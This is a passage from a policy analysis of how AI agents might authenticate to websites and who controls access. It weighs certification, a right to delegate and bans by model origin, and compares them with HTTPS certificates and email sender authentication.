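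The list's power depends on how sites treat an agent that signs correctly but isn't on it. Membership is a convenience if sites admit that agent at a modest request rate and raise the limit as it behaves well, but close to a licence if they treat it like any other suspicious bot. Wholesalers could reasonably start unlisted agents on a low limit, since the lamp firm needs only a few dozen pages an evening.

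The IETF's working group on Web Bot Auth has the same disagreement. Its charter excludes bots' reputations, so the group can standardise how an agent proves which key it holds without settling who decides whether that key is good enough. That leaves the decision with the companies that keep lists. Nottingham hopes authentication will put small bots on a more equal footing, but this depends on sites being willing to judge unfamiliar signers by their conduct, and Amazon's treatment of outside agents gives little reason to expect that.

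The group's proposal for anonymous authentication would solve part of the problem. If the credential showed only that the sender belonged to an accepted pool of senders, a site couldn't single out the lamp firm. But someone would still decide who could join the pool, and the site could still refuse everyone in it.

### Certification as a right of entry

A credential would be more attractive if the site had to admit any agent that held it. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, model this idea for agents that work inside a user's account. They ask who should decide whether a user may have software do what the user is allowed to do by hand.

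Their model has three parties: a user, an agent provider and a platform. Each first makes an investment that is useful mainly in dealing with the others and that no contract can fully specify. The user sets up workflows and ways to monitor the agent, the provider adapts the agent to the platform, and the platform spends on security and fraud prevention. They then bargain over the value they create together. The agent's activity may also harm the platform or other people.

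The user, the agent's provider and the platform divide the value they create using the Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the three could have joined. Suppose they create $12 together. If the platform can veto the agent, no two of them can create anything alone, and each gets $4. If the user has a protected right to use the agent, the user and provider might create $9 without the platform's cooperation. They would then get $5.50 each, and the platform would get $1. A provider that has to spend $5 in advance would build the agent only in the second case, even though the $12 it helps create exceeds that cost in both.

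Economists call this problem hold-up. People invest too little because they expect someone else to take much of the return later. The lamp firm is a user and a provider, so it pays for both kinds of preparation and can lose both investments when a platform shuts it out.

The model compares three ways of assigning control:

| | Who decides whether the agent may enter | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
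| Platform control | The platform, for any reason | Users and providers invest too little |
| User control | The user | Providers spend too little on preventing harm to others |
| Certified delegation | The user if the agent meets a standard, otherwise the platform | Depends on a good standard |

Under user control, an agent's provider may spend too little on safety because it bears only part of the harm the agent causes. It might not spend $1 on a safeguard that prevents $3 of fraud if it would bear only 50 cents of that loss. Certified delegation gives the provider a reason to spend the dollar, because an agent that meets a safety standard gets access that the platform can't withdraw merely because the agent is automated. The standard includes the user's authorisation, records of what the agent does, limits on its request rate and the ability to cancel its permission.

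According to Zhang and Xu, user control works better where users and agents create most of the value, and platform control works better where the main concerns are infrastructure, identity or other people's privacy. A strong right to delegate therefore seems better suited to a wholesaler's order page than to a social network, where an agent could copy messages other people wrote.

In Zhang and Xu's illustrative simulations, certified delegation wastes less value than either of the other arrangements. Zhang and Xu do not present the simulations as estimates for any real dispute, and they can't be used to judge whether a certificate for shopping agents would be worth its cost.

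A provider will apply for certification only if protected access is worth more than the cost of the certificate and any changes needed to meet the standard. If the audit costs $20,000, as in the earlier example, and protected access is worth five cents a task after other costs, the provider needs more than 400,000 tasks a year to justify applying. The lamp firm, which does 365, would stay uncertified even if its agent were safer than any large provider's, and platforms could keep refusing the agent.

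A cheap certificate would mainly exclude agents that were hard to make safe, which is the purpose of the scheme. If the certificate were expensive, it would mainly exclude small deployers, and certification would become an entry barrier. The same would happen if platforms controlled the standard. Amazon, for example, could require something that only its partners' agents had, and so control which agents were admitted.

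### The case for a right to delegate

Pattison and colleagues start from the user's rights instead of investment incentives. They propose three principles:

- **Delegation.** If a person may use a service, they should normally be able to use it through an authenticated agent.
- **Transparency.** Platforms should disclose which agents they block and why. Agents should identify themselves and show who authorised them.
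- **Proportional restriction.** A platform should restrict agents only to deal with a concrete risk, and by the least restrictive means that works.

If the lamp firm's agent loaded pages too often, a wholesaler could limit its request rate, but it couldn't ban the agent if a limit would solve the problem. A platform can legitimately restrict an agent to prevent fraud, protect privacy or reduce server load, but probably not to protect its own agent from competition.

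Pattison and colleagues argue that delegation requires identification, because a platform can't honour a user's permission without verifying it. This is a good argument for adopting the principles together. A law that only required agents to identify themselves would make the lamp firm easier to block without giving it any more protection.

Under the proposal, an agent should also be able to use services that allow anonymous users by showing that someone has authorised it, without naming that person by default. This would help a hobbyist who doesn't want every site to recognise them.

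One objection is that platforms can stop customers from lending their accounts to friends, so they should be able to exclude agents too. Pattison and colleagues reply that a friend might otherwise have paid for the service, but an agent would never have been a customer. This reply is strongest for self-hosted agents. When the lamp firm runs its own agent, no other AI company gains from the visit, whereas a hosted agent's provider may earn subscription fees from the activity and receive data about it, as Perplexity received screenshots.

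Platforms also raise the more practical objection of cost, and told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one request might generate 20 times as much traffic as a person would. Pattison and colleagues respond that most of today's automated load comes from scrapers collecting training data, which the principles wouldn't protect. A platform could also limit heavy use or charge for it without banning agents, so cost is a better reason to charge agents than to block them.

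The argument about advertising is harder to answer. If agents do the browsing, people see fewer adverts, and some sites may lose the income that pays for their content. Pattison and colleagues compare agents to ad blockers, which users may legally install. But a site doesn't have to serve people who use ad blockers, and some sites turn them away. Pattison and colleagues also suggest that agents could make small payments for content, though this is still mostly a hope. The case for compelling access is stronger against a dominant platform with its own agent than against a small publisher that depends on adverts.

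Current US law would give the lamp firm little of this. Pattison and colleagues point out that the Supreme Court's 2004 *Trinko* decision affirmed a general rule that companies have no duty to help competitors, which makes an antitrust claim difficult. They think the FTC might be able to treat secret blocking as deceptive if a platform implies that customers have full access. That could force a platform to disclose that it blocks agents, but not to stop blocking them.

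### Refusing a deployer and refusing a model

A wholesaler that refuses the lamp firm over an unpaid bill is judging the firm's conduct, and the firm can pay the bill, dispute it or buy elsewhere. If the wholesaler instead refuses every agent that runs Qwen, six months of prompt payment won't help. The firm can switch to another model, but it will have to test its agent again and will lose whatever it taught the old model about its parts.

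If researchers found that a particular version of a model obeys instructions hidden in product descriptions, a wholesaler could sensibly refuse that version until deployers had fixed the problem. A ban on all models from one country would also block versions with no known faults, and deployers couldn't regain access by fixing anything.

Such a ban could result from a law that doesn't regulate agents' access to websites. Suppose the United States barred Chinese models from work on federal contracts. If every agent's ID listed its model, a wholesaler with federal contracts could refuse all agents whose IDs listed a Chinese one. It might do so even if the law covered only the wholesaler's own software, because a blanket ban would be simpler than getting legal advice. A traffic-filtering company could then offer the same ban to all its customers as a single setting.

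The field would also be unreliable. A start-up that retrained Qwen and renamed the result could enter the new name, while the lamp firm, which entered "Qwen", would be turned away, so the honest deployer would again do worse. Checking the field would require a list of approved models and hardware attestation, which would bring its costs to independent deployers.

If many websites banned Chinese models, some deployers would switch to American open-weight models, and others would return to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Chinese models dominate American enterprise spending on open models, so these three companies could gain far more from such a ban than from a rule that burdened only small deployers. A requirement to identify only the deployer would not give websites a field for filtering out Chinese models.

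## What happened when websites needed certificates?

Website owners once had a similar problem to the lamp firm. To offer visitors a secure connection, they needed a certificate from one of a few companies that browsers trusted, which cost money and took some skill to install. Today nearly every page people open on the public web comes from a site with a certificate, usually a free one, and the companies that used to sell most of them have lost most of the market. This is good evidence that a near-universal requirement can avoid hurting small operators, though it worked partly because a certificate proves very little.

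### What a certificate proves

HTTPS is the encrypted version of the protocol browsers use to fetch pages. When a customer opens lamps.example over HTTPS, the site sends a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to that domain. The browser checks that the site holds the matching private key and sets up an encrypted connection, so nobody on the same café network can read or alter the page.

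A certificate authority, the issuer in this system, signs the statement after checking that the applicant is entitled to the name. The browser accepts the signature only if it leads back to an authority on a built-in list called a root store. The maker of the browser or operating system controls that list. The lamp firm therefore has to satisfy an authority that has itself satisfied the browser makers.

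Certificate authorities offer three levels of validation. For domain validation, the applicant shows control of the domain name. For organisation validation, the authority also examines the applicant's business registration, and for extended validation it investigates more thoroughly. The encryption is the same at every level.

### Buying a certificate before 2015

*Let's Encrypt*, a 2019 paper by Aas, Barnes and colleagues, the founders of a free certificate authority, describes the old certificate market as expensive and confusing. In 2015 the five largest authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one domain, with prices ranging from $69 at GoDaddy to $399 at Symantec. Browsers treated these certificates identically, so the extra $330 didn't buy a more secure connection. StartCom gave certificates away for non-commercial use but charged to cancel them, which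 became a problem when the Heartbleed bug forced many sites to cancel theirs.

The work put people off too. An administrator had to generate a key, prove control of the domain by hand, sometimes wait for days, and then edit the server's settings. Installation alone often took more than an hour, and the administrator had to repeat the whole process every year or so. Owners let about a fifth of certificates expire before renewing them.

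Symantec, Comodo and GoDaddy had issued three-quarters of the certificates on public websites, according to figures from the research firm Netcraft in a forum thread, *Counting SSL certificates*. In 2015, 55–70% of page loads were still unencrypted.

### How Let's Encrypt made certificates free

Let's Encrypt, run by the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), opened to the public in December 2015. It offers only domain validation, because that is the only check that can be fully automated.

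A program on the lamp firm's server asks for a certificate for lamps.example, and Let's Encrypt replies with a random code. The program puts the code in a file at an agreed place on the site. Let's Encrypt fetches the file, takes this as proof that the applicant controls the site, and issues a certificate that lasts 90 days. The program repeats these steps before the certificate expires, so the owners don't have to renew it themselves. An attacker who can redirect the site's traffic can also pass the check.

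The IETF made the ACME protocol an open standard, so other authorities can offer the same service and anyone can write software for it. By 2019, around 200 hosting companies had built Let's Encrypt into their services, and many small site owners got a certificate without doing anything.

Automation keeps the cost of certificates very low. Let's Encrypt (2025) expected to spend about $4.5 million that year, and Aas (2025) reports in *A Note from our Executive Director* that it serves more than 700 million websites. That is about two-thirds of a cent per site. If each site needed even $5 of someone's time, that labor would cost $3.5 billion.

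Let's Encrypt also needed browsers to accept its certificates. It could apply to join the root stores, but older phones might not receive the updated list for years. Buying a root that browsers already trusted would have cost an estimated $1–8 million. Instead, IdenTrust, an established authority, vouched for Let's Encrypt with its own signature, so existing browsers accepted the new certificates at once. ISRG's *10 years* (2025) acknowledges that the service couldn't have launched without IdenTrust.

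Rival schemes for free website authentication failed because browsers had to change before site owners got any benefit, and browser makers had no reason to change until sites joined. Web Bot Auth could have the same problem, since both agents and websites have to adopt it. Its chances are better, though, because a few traffic-filtering companies can add the check for many websites at once.

### Growth first, penalties later

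*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the encrypted share of page loads in Chrome rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. ISRG's figures from Firefox are lower, at about 80% worldwide.

Let's Encrypt accounted for only part of the growth in encryption. Aas and colleagues followed about 141,000 popular sites from 2015 to January 2019, and the number without encryption fell from 62,142 to 20,362. At the end, 30,229 of the sites used Let's Encrypt, and some of those had switched from another authority. At least 11,500 sites must therefore have started encrypting with another issuer's certificate.

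Chan and colleagues say that HTTPS spread without central enforcement, through awareness of its benefits and pressure from browser makers, search engines and others. That seems right for the years of fastest growth. But browser makers can in effect require HTTPS, and they have moved steadily towards doing so. By 2019 Chrome and Firefox had begun to mark unencrypted sites as insecure. Google later scheduled a change for October 2026 that would make Chrome ask for the user's permission before a first visit to any public site without HTTPS.

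Small sites benefited greatly because the penalties arrived only after complying had become free and hosting companies would often do it for them. If Google had introduced the permission screen in 2015, a small shop would have needed money and expertise to avoid losing visitors. Agent identity is closer to the 2015 stage, because signing is still rare.

Even free certificates left some people out. Pages on home and office networks still have trouble getting one, because addresses such as 192.168.0.1 exist on millions of networks and have no single owner for an authority to check. Attack & Defense's *HTTPS First in Firefox 136* (2025) found that these pages made up 5.5% of Firefox page loads, more than twice the share of unencrypted pages on the public internet. Google left private networks out of its planned warning. A hobbyist who runs an agent on a laptop and has no domain would need a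 similar exemption, or a name under someone else's domain. Some makers of home routers already give each device a name under the company's domain.

### Who lost the market

W3Techs' *Market share yearly trends for SSL certificate authorities* (2026) gives these shares of websites that have a certificate:

| Authority | January 2016 | November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Let's Encrypt | Under 0.1% | 67.5% |
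| GlobalSign | 9.0% | 22.1% |
| Sectigo (formerly Comodo) | 40.7% | 4.6% |
| GoDaddy | 12.7% | 3.6% |
| DigiCert | 3.1% | 1.6% |

The list omits Symantec, which probably accounts for most of the missing third in 2016. The shares also depend on whose root a certificate leads back to. The digital rights group EFF pointed out that W3Techs used to count Let's Encrypt's certificates as IdenTrust's. GlobalSign's share may likewise include certificates from authorities it vouches for.

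The market is more concentrated than before. The sum of squared market shares, a measure of concentration, rose from at most about 3,000 in 2016 to about 5,100 now. But the near-universal need for certificates didn't entrench the old leaders. Sectigo lost almost nine-tenths of its share, mainly to Let's Encrypt, a newcomer that charges nothing. So a rise in concentration after an identity rule wouldn't by itself show that the rule had harmed small deployers. It would matter much more whether the leading issuer had a product of its own to favour. An AI company that issued identities would have one, unlike Let's Encrypt. The main risk with Let's Encrypt is that two-thirds of these websites depend on one organisation, which got 83% of its funding from corporate sponsors in 2018.

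The five older authorities that had charged an average of $178 were charging the same or more in 2019. They still had the big customers. Let's Encrypt supplied 35% of the million most popular sites that used HTTPS, but only 5% of the top thousand.

### Browser makers as gatekeepers

An authority can't do business on the public web unless the main browsers accept its certificates. Ma, Austgen and colleagues found in *Tracing Your Roots* that nearly all the software they examined took its list of authorities, directly or indirectly, from Apple, Microsoft or Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Google now has its own list for Chrome. Each of these companies runs a root programme, which sets the rules for authorities and can remove one that breaks them.

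Symantec had issued more than 30% of valid certificates as of January 2015, so it was too big to remove all at once. In March 2017, Google said its investigation, which began with 127 improperly issued Symantec certificates, had grown to cover at least 30,000. Symantec had also let at least four other organisations issue certificates through its systems without proper supervision. Google proposed to stop accepting Symantec's existing certificates in stages. CircleID's *Google to Distrust Symantec Issued Certificates Amid Misuse* (2017) reported that Symantec strongly objected. Within six months, Symantec had announced that it would sell the business to DigiCert, and Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set October 2018 as the date when Chrome would stop trusting the last of Symantec's old infrastructure.

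Entrust also lost browsers' trust, over less dramatic failings. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of compliance failures and unmet promises, and announced that Chrome would by default reject certificates Entrust issued after 11 November 2024. Google's test is whether an authority's value to Chrome users exceeds the risk of keeping it. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Entrust's chief executive, Wilkinson (2024), admitted that the company had misread industry rules and let customers keep faulty certificates past the five-day limit, but described some of the faults as unrelated to security. Mozilla and Apple also stopped trusting new Entrust certificates, according to *Bringing Stability to an Uncertain World* (Nelson, 2025), a blog post from Entrust's competitor DigiCert. Entrust then sold its public certificate business to Sectigo (Entrust,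 2025).

Google also runs a certificate authority, so it has a conflict of interest. Still, neither removal looks like an attack on a competitor. Both companies had broken published rules, Google gave its reasons in public, and other browser makers reached the same conclusion about Entrust. Careless issuers are dangerous because browsers will accept a false certificate from any authority on the list.

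Website owners had to replace their certificates even though they had done nothing wrong. In the public discussion of Google's proposal, one owner complained that the earlier removal of StartCom had destroyed their site, and that StartCom had charged less than a tenth of what the big American authorities did. Customers of Symantec and Entrust could at least choose among many other authorities. If Cloudflare stopped accepting the lamp firm's issuer of agent identities and only two others existed, the firm might not be able to afford either.

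The European Union has tried to limit the browser makers' power by requiring browsers to accept legal-identity certificates from government-approved authorities. *OpenID for European Digital Identity* (2026) describes the browser makers' objection that this would replace their security expertise with weaker official criteria, and notes that Mozilla's requirements are stricter and more open to public scrutiny. A government that overrode private lists of approved agent-identity issuers would face the same choice between wider access and the gatekeeper's higher standards.

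Some designs for agent identity copy the structure of root programmes. *OpenAgenet / OAN Yellow Paper* (2026) proposes a central root that authorises the organisations registering agents. It acknowledges that anyone who gained control of the root's governance could authorise malicious registrars, and that ordinary signature checks wouldn't reveal this.

### Valid certificates on fraudulent sites

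A fraudster who registers a lookalike of a bank's domain controls the lookalike, so they can get a domain-validated certificate for it as easily as the lamp firm can for its own domain. *PhiShark2026* (2026), a dataset on phishing websites (sites that impersonate others to steal passwords or money), reports that valid certificates are now common on them. Excluding scans of sites on free hosting, 68.0% of the phishing scans and 38.3% of the benign ones found certificates issued by Let's Encrypt.

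On those figures, a Let's Encrypt certificate is slight evidence of fraud. If one site in 1,000 were fraudulent overall, about 1.8 in 1,000 sites with Let's Encrypt certificates would be. That signal is far too weak to act on, because refusing the certificates would block more than 500 honest sites for each fraudulent one.

Let's Encrypt used to check applicants against Google's list of dangerous sites but stopped. Aas and colleagues argue that an authority is badly placed to police content, which can change minutes after it issues a certificate. Its only sanction, withdrawing the certificate, is crude because it affects the whole domain. They ask whether a major news site should lose its certificate over one infected advert. Browser makers can see individual pages and warn users about them. They have also moved away from presenting encryption as a mark of approval and now warn users when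 it is missing.

Certificates that required a check of legal identity were supposed to do better. With extended validation, browsers showed the company's name in the address bar. But researchers found that people didn't notice or understand the difference between validation levels, and by 2019 the makers of Chrome, Firefox and Safari had removed the special display or were about to. More than 83% of the top 100 sites still had organisation or extended validation then, compared with 18% of all trusted certificates. The change helped small sites, because large companies could no longer buy a more impressive display in the address bar.

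The lamp firm can't count on the same relief. Extended validation lost its value because people ignored it in the address bar. A wholesaler's traffic filter would check the identity level on every request, and could reject anything below the highest without anyone noticing the lost orders. A costly agent credential could therefore keep favouring large firms long after its website equivalent stopped mattering.

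### The cheap and the costly certificate for agents

Domain validation was enough for HTTPS because encryption protects visitors from eavesdroppers even if nobody knows who owns the site. Advocates of agent identity usually want to find the person responsible for an agent, and control of a domain doesn't establish who that is. The more a rule requires beyond a domain check, the less it can rely on the automated checks that made certificates free, because checking a legal identity or an agent's conduct usually takes somebody's time.

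Browsers accept every valid certificate from an authority on their trusted list, and no browser maker gains by keeping small websites out. A marketplace with its own shopping agent, however, may gain by refusing outside agents.

| Agent requirement | Closest website certificate | Cost of checking one more deployer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A signature with a key on the deployer's own domain | Domain validation | Almost nothing |
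| Registration in which deployers vouch for themselves | Domain validation in cost, though nobody checks the claims | Almost nothing |
| A checked legal identity | Organisation or extended validation | Staff time, or very little if a bank or state has already done the check |
| Vetting by a payment network | Extended validation, plus a judgement about risk | Staff time, and perhaps continued monitoring |
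| Certification of an agent's safety or exact model | None | Testing, repeated when the agent changes |

Estonia's planned agent code is unusual because it would provide a verified legal identity for roughly the price of a domain check. Registering under the draft AI AGENT Act could be about as easy as getting a free certificate if the FTC accepts self-attestation and automates the evaluation, but as slow and costly as extended validation if people examine each small deployer by hand.

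## What happened when email senders had to authenticate?

Email has already gone through a change similar to the one Web Bot Auth would bring to agents. Three open standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, let anyone with a domain show that a message comes from it, without paying a fee or asking permission. Google and Yahoo made them practically compulsory for large senders in 2024, and Microsoft followed in 2025. The standards cost small senders very little. But Gmail and Outlook.com still block messages from some people who run their own mail servers, or file them as spam, because Google and Microsoft also score each sender's reputation and don't publish how.

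### How SPF, DKIM and DMARC work

The protocol that carries email dates from the 1980s and doesn't check who sent a message, so anyone can put orders@lamps.example in the From line. To make forgery harder, the lamp firm can publish three short records in the Domain Name System (DNS), the public directory that computers use to look up domains. They might look like this:

```
# SPF: only this server may send our mail
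lamps.example  TXT  "v=spf1 ip4:203.0.113.25 -all"

# DKIM: the public key for checking our signatures
mail._domainkey.lamps.example  TXT  "v=DKIM1; p=MIIBIj..."

# DMARC: refuse messages that fail the checks
_dmarc.lamps.example  TXT  "v=DMARC1; p=reject"
```

SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lists the servers that may send mail for a domain. When a message arrives, the receiving server looks up the list and checks whether the sending server's network address is on it.

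With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the firm's mail server signs each message with a private key, and the receiver checks the signature with the public key in the DNS record. A valid signature shows that someone with the domain's key sent the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts since. Web Bot Auth does much the same for web requests.

A fraudster could pass both checks with their own domain and still deceive people by showing lamps.example in the From line. SPF checks a return address that most readers never see, and a DKIM signature can come from any domain. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) prevents this by requiring SPF or DKIM to pass for the domain in the From line. In its DMARC record, the firm also asks receiving servers to deliver messages that fail as usual (p=none), treat them as suspicious (p=quarantine) or refuse them (p=reject).

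Forwarding can break these checks. If a customer forwards mail from an old address to a new one, the message arrives from a server that isn't on the original sender's SPF list. The DKIM signature usually remains valid, unless the forwarding service changes the text, as many mailing lists do.

### How the mailbox companies made authentication compulsory

Most of the pressure to adopt the standards came from the companies that run the biggest free mailbox services. Google's *Email sender guidelines*, Yahoo's *FAQs* and Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* set out the rules. Twilio, which sends email for other businesses, describes Yahoo's rules in more detail.

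| Receiver | Start | Who counts as a bulk sender | Bulk senders need | Smaller senders need |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | February 2024 | About 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF or DKIM |
| Yahoo | February 2024 | "Significant volume"; Yahoo won't give a number | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF and DKIM, according to Twilio |
| Microsoft | May 2025 | More than 5,000 messages a day to Outlook.com accounts | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | Nothing, though Microsoft recommends all three |

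The lamp firm might send 50 messages a day, so it would need only one or two of the records. Google also expects every sender to use an encrypted connection and to have DNS records that match the server's name to its address. Bulk senders must offer one-click unsubscribing from marketing messages. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, a domain that reaches the threshold on a single day remains a bulk sender permanently, so one big mailing to customers could make the firm subject to the stricter rules.

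Enforcement became tougher over time. Microsoft announced its rules on 2 April 2025 and changed the penalty on 29 April (Puneeth, *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*, 2025). Windows Report's *Microsoft brings strict rules for bulk sending of Outlook emails* quotes Microsoft as saying it would reject failing messages so that neither side would wonder why a message was in the junk folder. BetaNews' *Microsoft cracks down on bulk email with strict new Outlook rules* (2025) reported that rejections began on 5 May, although Microsoft's policy page still describes the junk folder as the first step. Google started rejecting more non-compliant mail in November 2025, though Spam Resource's *Google warns* (2025) pointed out that the requirements hadn't changed.

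Strict rules can also block legitimate mail. Microsoft requires bulk senders' messages to pass both SPF and DKIM, which is difficult when a message is forwarded. In a comment under Microsoft's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*, a customer describes buying event tickets with a personal address they had used for more than 20 years, which now forwarded to Outlook.com. The verification message never arrived, and the customer suspected that Outlook.com had rejected it.

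### What the rules achieved

Most of the published results come from Google. Before it introduced the bulk-sender rules, Google began requiring some form of authentication, and its *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* reports that the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received then fell by 75%. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports that Google later credited the 2024 rules with a 65% reduction in unauthenticated messages and 265 billion fewer of them in 2024. Valimail sells DMARC services, so it has an interest in the rules looking successful. If the 65% and the 265 billion refer to the same drop, people still sent Gmail users about 140 billion unauthenticated messages that year.

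Outsiders can't check these figures, because only Google sees all the mail that reaches Gmail. The figures also measure compliance more than safety, because a spammer who adds a DKIM signature reduces the number of unauthenticated messages as much as an honest firm does.

Scam reports are closer to what users care about. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* says users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. But Google attributes the drop to several new security features, so authentication could account for any share of it.

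Adoption is easier to verify because the records are public. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025), a scan of 12.8 million domains, found SPF records on 79.3% of those set up to receive mail. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) tracks email settings for a list of the million most popular domains. The number of these domains with DMARC records jumped when the Google and Yahoo rules arrived, and was 458,467 by July 2026. Only 46.9% of the owners of domains with DMARC records asked receivers to quarantine or reject every failing message, and that share had fallen slightly over the previous month.

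About a fifth of the records were the same minimal line, with no request for receivers to act on messages or send reports. Google accepts such a record, so many domain owners did only what the rule required. That made compliance easy for small senders, but such a record gives them almost no protection from forgery.

### Why authenticated mail still ends up in spam

A spammer can buy a domain, publish the same three records and pass every check. Authentication makes it harder to use someone else's domain, but it doesn't show that a message is wanted. Google therefore treats DMARC as one of several factors in deciding how to handle a message, and limits spam complaints even for senders who authenticate.

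A lot of phishing also comes from the networks of reputable companies. *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024) found that three networks belonging to Amazon and Microsoft sent 31% of the phishing in its dataset. Phishing made up less than 0.1% of each network's mail, so blocking one would stop more than 999 other messages for every phishing email. About two-thirds of the networks with the highest concentrations of phishing offered hosting services. The researchers suspect that attackers rent a server from such a company, send a burst of phishing and move on. These figures describe senders' networks, not their SPF or DKIM results, but they help explain why receivers want more evidence than a valid signature.

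They also suggest why the lamp firm could have trouble. It rents a cheap server, perhaps from the same company the attackers use, and a receiver that distrusts that company's whole network will distrust the firm too.

Yahoo says the factors it considers include the reputations of the sender's network address, domain and wider network, as well as DKIM and DMARC results, but it doesn't publish their weights. Google lets senders see some of their own reputation data, and warns that senders who share a network address also share its reputation. A new sender should start with a small number of messages and increase slowly, because Google may limit the sender's mail if the volume suddenly doubles.

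Google also asks all senders to keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3%, a limit that a small sender can exceed with a single complaint. If the lamp firm sent a newsletter to 200 Gmail users and one reported it, the rate would be 0.5%. A company that sent a million messages could receive almost 3,000 complaints and stay under the limit. Google may not apply the percentage so strictly to very small mailings, but the firm can't tell from the published rules.

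Getting help with delivery problems is harder still. Google offers it only to bulk senders that meet every requirement, which seems to leave small senders without an equivalent route. Yahoo lets new senders ask for a review, but doesn't guarantee that their mail will reach the inbox. Neither company offers a simple way onto a list of approved senders, as Cloudflare does for agents.

### Running an independent mail server

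In *After self-hosting my email for twenty-three years*, Fenollosa (2022) describes giving up and moving to a large provider. Fenollosa had set up SPF, DKIM, DMARC and matching DNS records, got full marks from a testing service, and had sent only personal mail, and no spam, from the server's address for ten years. Big providers still blocked the messages, which Fenollosa attributes to public and private blocklists. Some receivers deleted messages without returning an error, so Fenollosa had nothing to correct.

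This happened well before the 2024 rules, so they can't have caused it. Failure to authenticate didn't cause it either. Fenollosa proposes changing the blocklists: bans should start at ten minutes and grow with repeated spam, senders shouldn't be punished for a neighbour's behaviour, and they should be able to appeal, even for a fee.

Similar complaints continued after the rules took effect. Sean Kamath, who runs two small servers for family members, commented on Berezin's article that Google usually marks the servers' mail as spam and Hotmail says they are on a blocklist. Berezin replied that the blocklist is almost always Microsoft's own internal one. Microsoft has a removal form, which sometimes works and sometimes gets no answer or a standard reply. In an undated notice to senders, Microsoft also acknowledged an issue that may cause it to temporarily reject certain addresses at higher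 rates.

Some independent operators do succeed. In *email self-hosting*, storner (2025), a commenter on the Linux news site LWN, reports running a mail server for €9 a month and says the hard part is learning all the details that the big receivers expect. *Self-hosting email the hard way from your own routable IPv4 block up* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes a server that has been running since the late 1990s. DKIM is free, but getting a clean reputation can take a lot of trouble. To avoid inheriting a bad one from previous users or neighbours, Madhavapeddy and a friend waited about six months for a private block of 256 network addresses and had to pay an annual membership fee to the European address registry.

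These accounts can't show how common the problem is, because people whose mail gets through have little reason to write about it. They all describe authentication as manageable to configure and reputation as harder to control.

A small firm can also pay a company to send its mail. Coinerella's *Don't host email yourself* (2026) recommends this because commercial senders maintain good reputations across thousands of customers and know the staff at the receiving companies. They can also deal with receivers that distrust an address because it has sent too little mail, a problem that even well-behaved small senders can have. The firm keeps its own domain but depends on the sending company for access, much like an agent that goes through Browserbase.

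### Did authentication make email more concentrated?

Email was becoming more concentrated long before the authentication rules. In *Who's Got Your Mail?*, Liu, Akiwate and colleagues (2021) followed 93,538 domains that stayed among the million most popular from 2017 to 2021. They used each domain's DNS records and the way its mail server identified itself to work out which company handled its incoming mail.

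| Who handled incoming mail | June 2017 | June 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 26.2% | 28.5% |
| Microsoft | 7.9% | 10.8% |
| Five largest companies | 40.1% | 49.0% |
| The domain's owner | 11.7% | 7.9% |

Berezin's longer series shows the same trend. The share of popular domains with their own mail server fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in July 2026, when Google had 21.8% and Microsoft 16.8%. Berezin relies on the names in DNS records, so some customers of security companies look as if they run their own servers. This probably explains why Berezin's figure for independent servers is so much higher than Liu and colleagues', and it makes joining the two series an unreliable way to measure what happened after 2021. The list of popular domains behind Berezin's figures also changed in 2022.

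The decline averaged about 2.2 percentage points a year over the decade. Berezin reports a fall of half a point in the latest 30 days, which would be about six points a year if it continued. The decline could be accelerating, but one month's change may be noise. Isolating the effect of the 2024 rules would require comparing similar domains with and without the new burden, and none of these studies includes that comparison.

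A more basic problem is that these studies count which providers receive mail for a domain, whereas the authentication rules apply to sending it. The lamp firm could use Google for its inbox and its own server for order confirmations. A firm that can't get its outgoing mail delivered may move everything to Google, but a firm might also choose Google for its calendar or spam filter.

There are other explanations. *Heads in the Clouds* (2021) describes Dutch universities that moved their email to Microsoft to get a common platform and better security. Filtering spam also takes work. Madhavapeddy's server rejects more than 90% of incoming spam attempts with its first filter, then runs several more on what remains. Holzbauer, Ullrich and colleagues found in *Not that Simple* (2022) that the number of technical standards documents related to email had grown from under 100 to nearly 500 in two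 decades. SPF, DKIM and DMARC are only a small part of that burden.

*An evidence-based and critical analysis of the Fediverse decentralization promises* (2024) suggests that blocking by large receivers adds to the concentration, but does not measure by how much. As firms move their email to Google or Microsoft, those companies' decisions matter more to everyone who remains independent.

The two companies are less dominant among ordinary domains. DNS Archive's *State of Email DNS 2026* (2026), which covers 30 million domains, found that about three-quarters use neither. Many small firms get their email from the company that hosts their website. In Liu and colleagues' random sample of 580,537 .com domains, only 1,836 (about 0.3%) used self-hosted email in June 2021. Even serious harm to independent operators from the later rules would therefore hardly change market shares.

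### What an open standard can't guarantee

A small shop's website certificate works as well as a bank's, but a mail receiver that finds a valid DKIM signature still has to decide whether it wants the message. Services that receive agents' requests face a similar decision, because they care about what the agent will do. Free signatures alone are therefore unlikely to give the lamp firm's agent the equal treatment that free certificates gave its website.

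The number of receivers matters as much as whether the standard is open. A bad score at Gmail cuts a sender off from a large share of its customers. If all twelve wholesalers used the same traffic filter, a bad private score in that filter could cut the lamp firm off from all of them. The firm might also struggle to find out why. Google returns a specific error code when SPF or DKIM fails, so the sender knows what to fix, but Fenollosa's messages disappeared without explanation.

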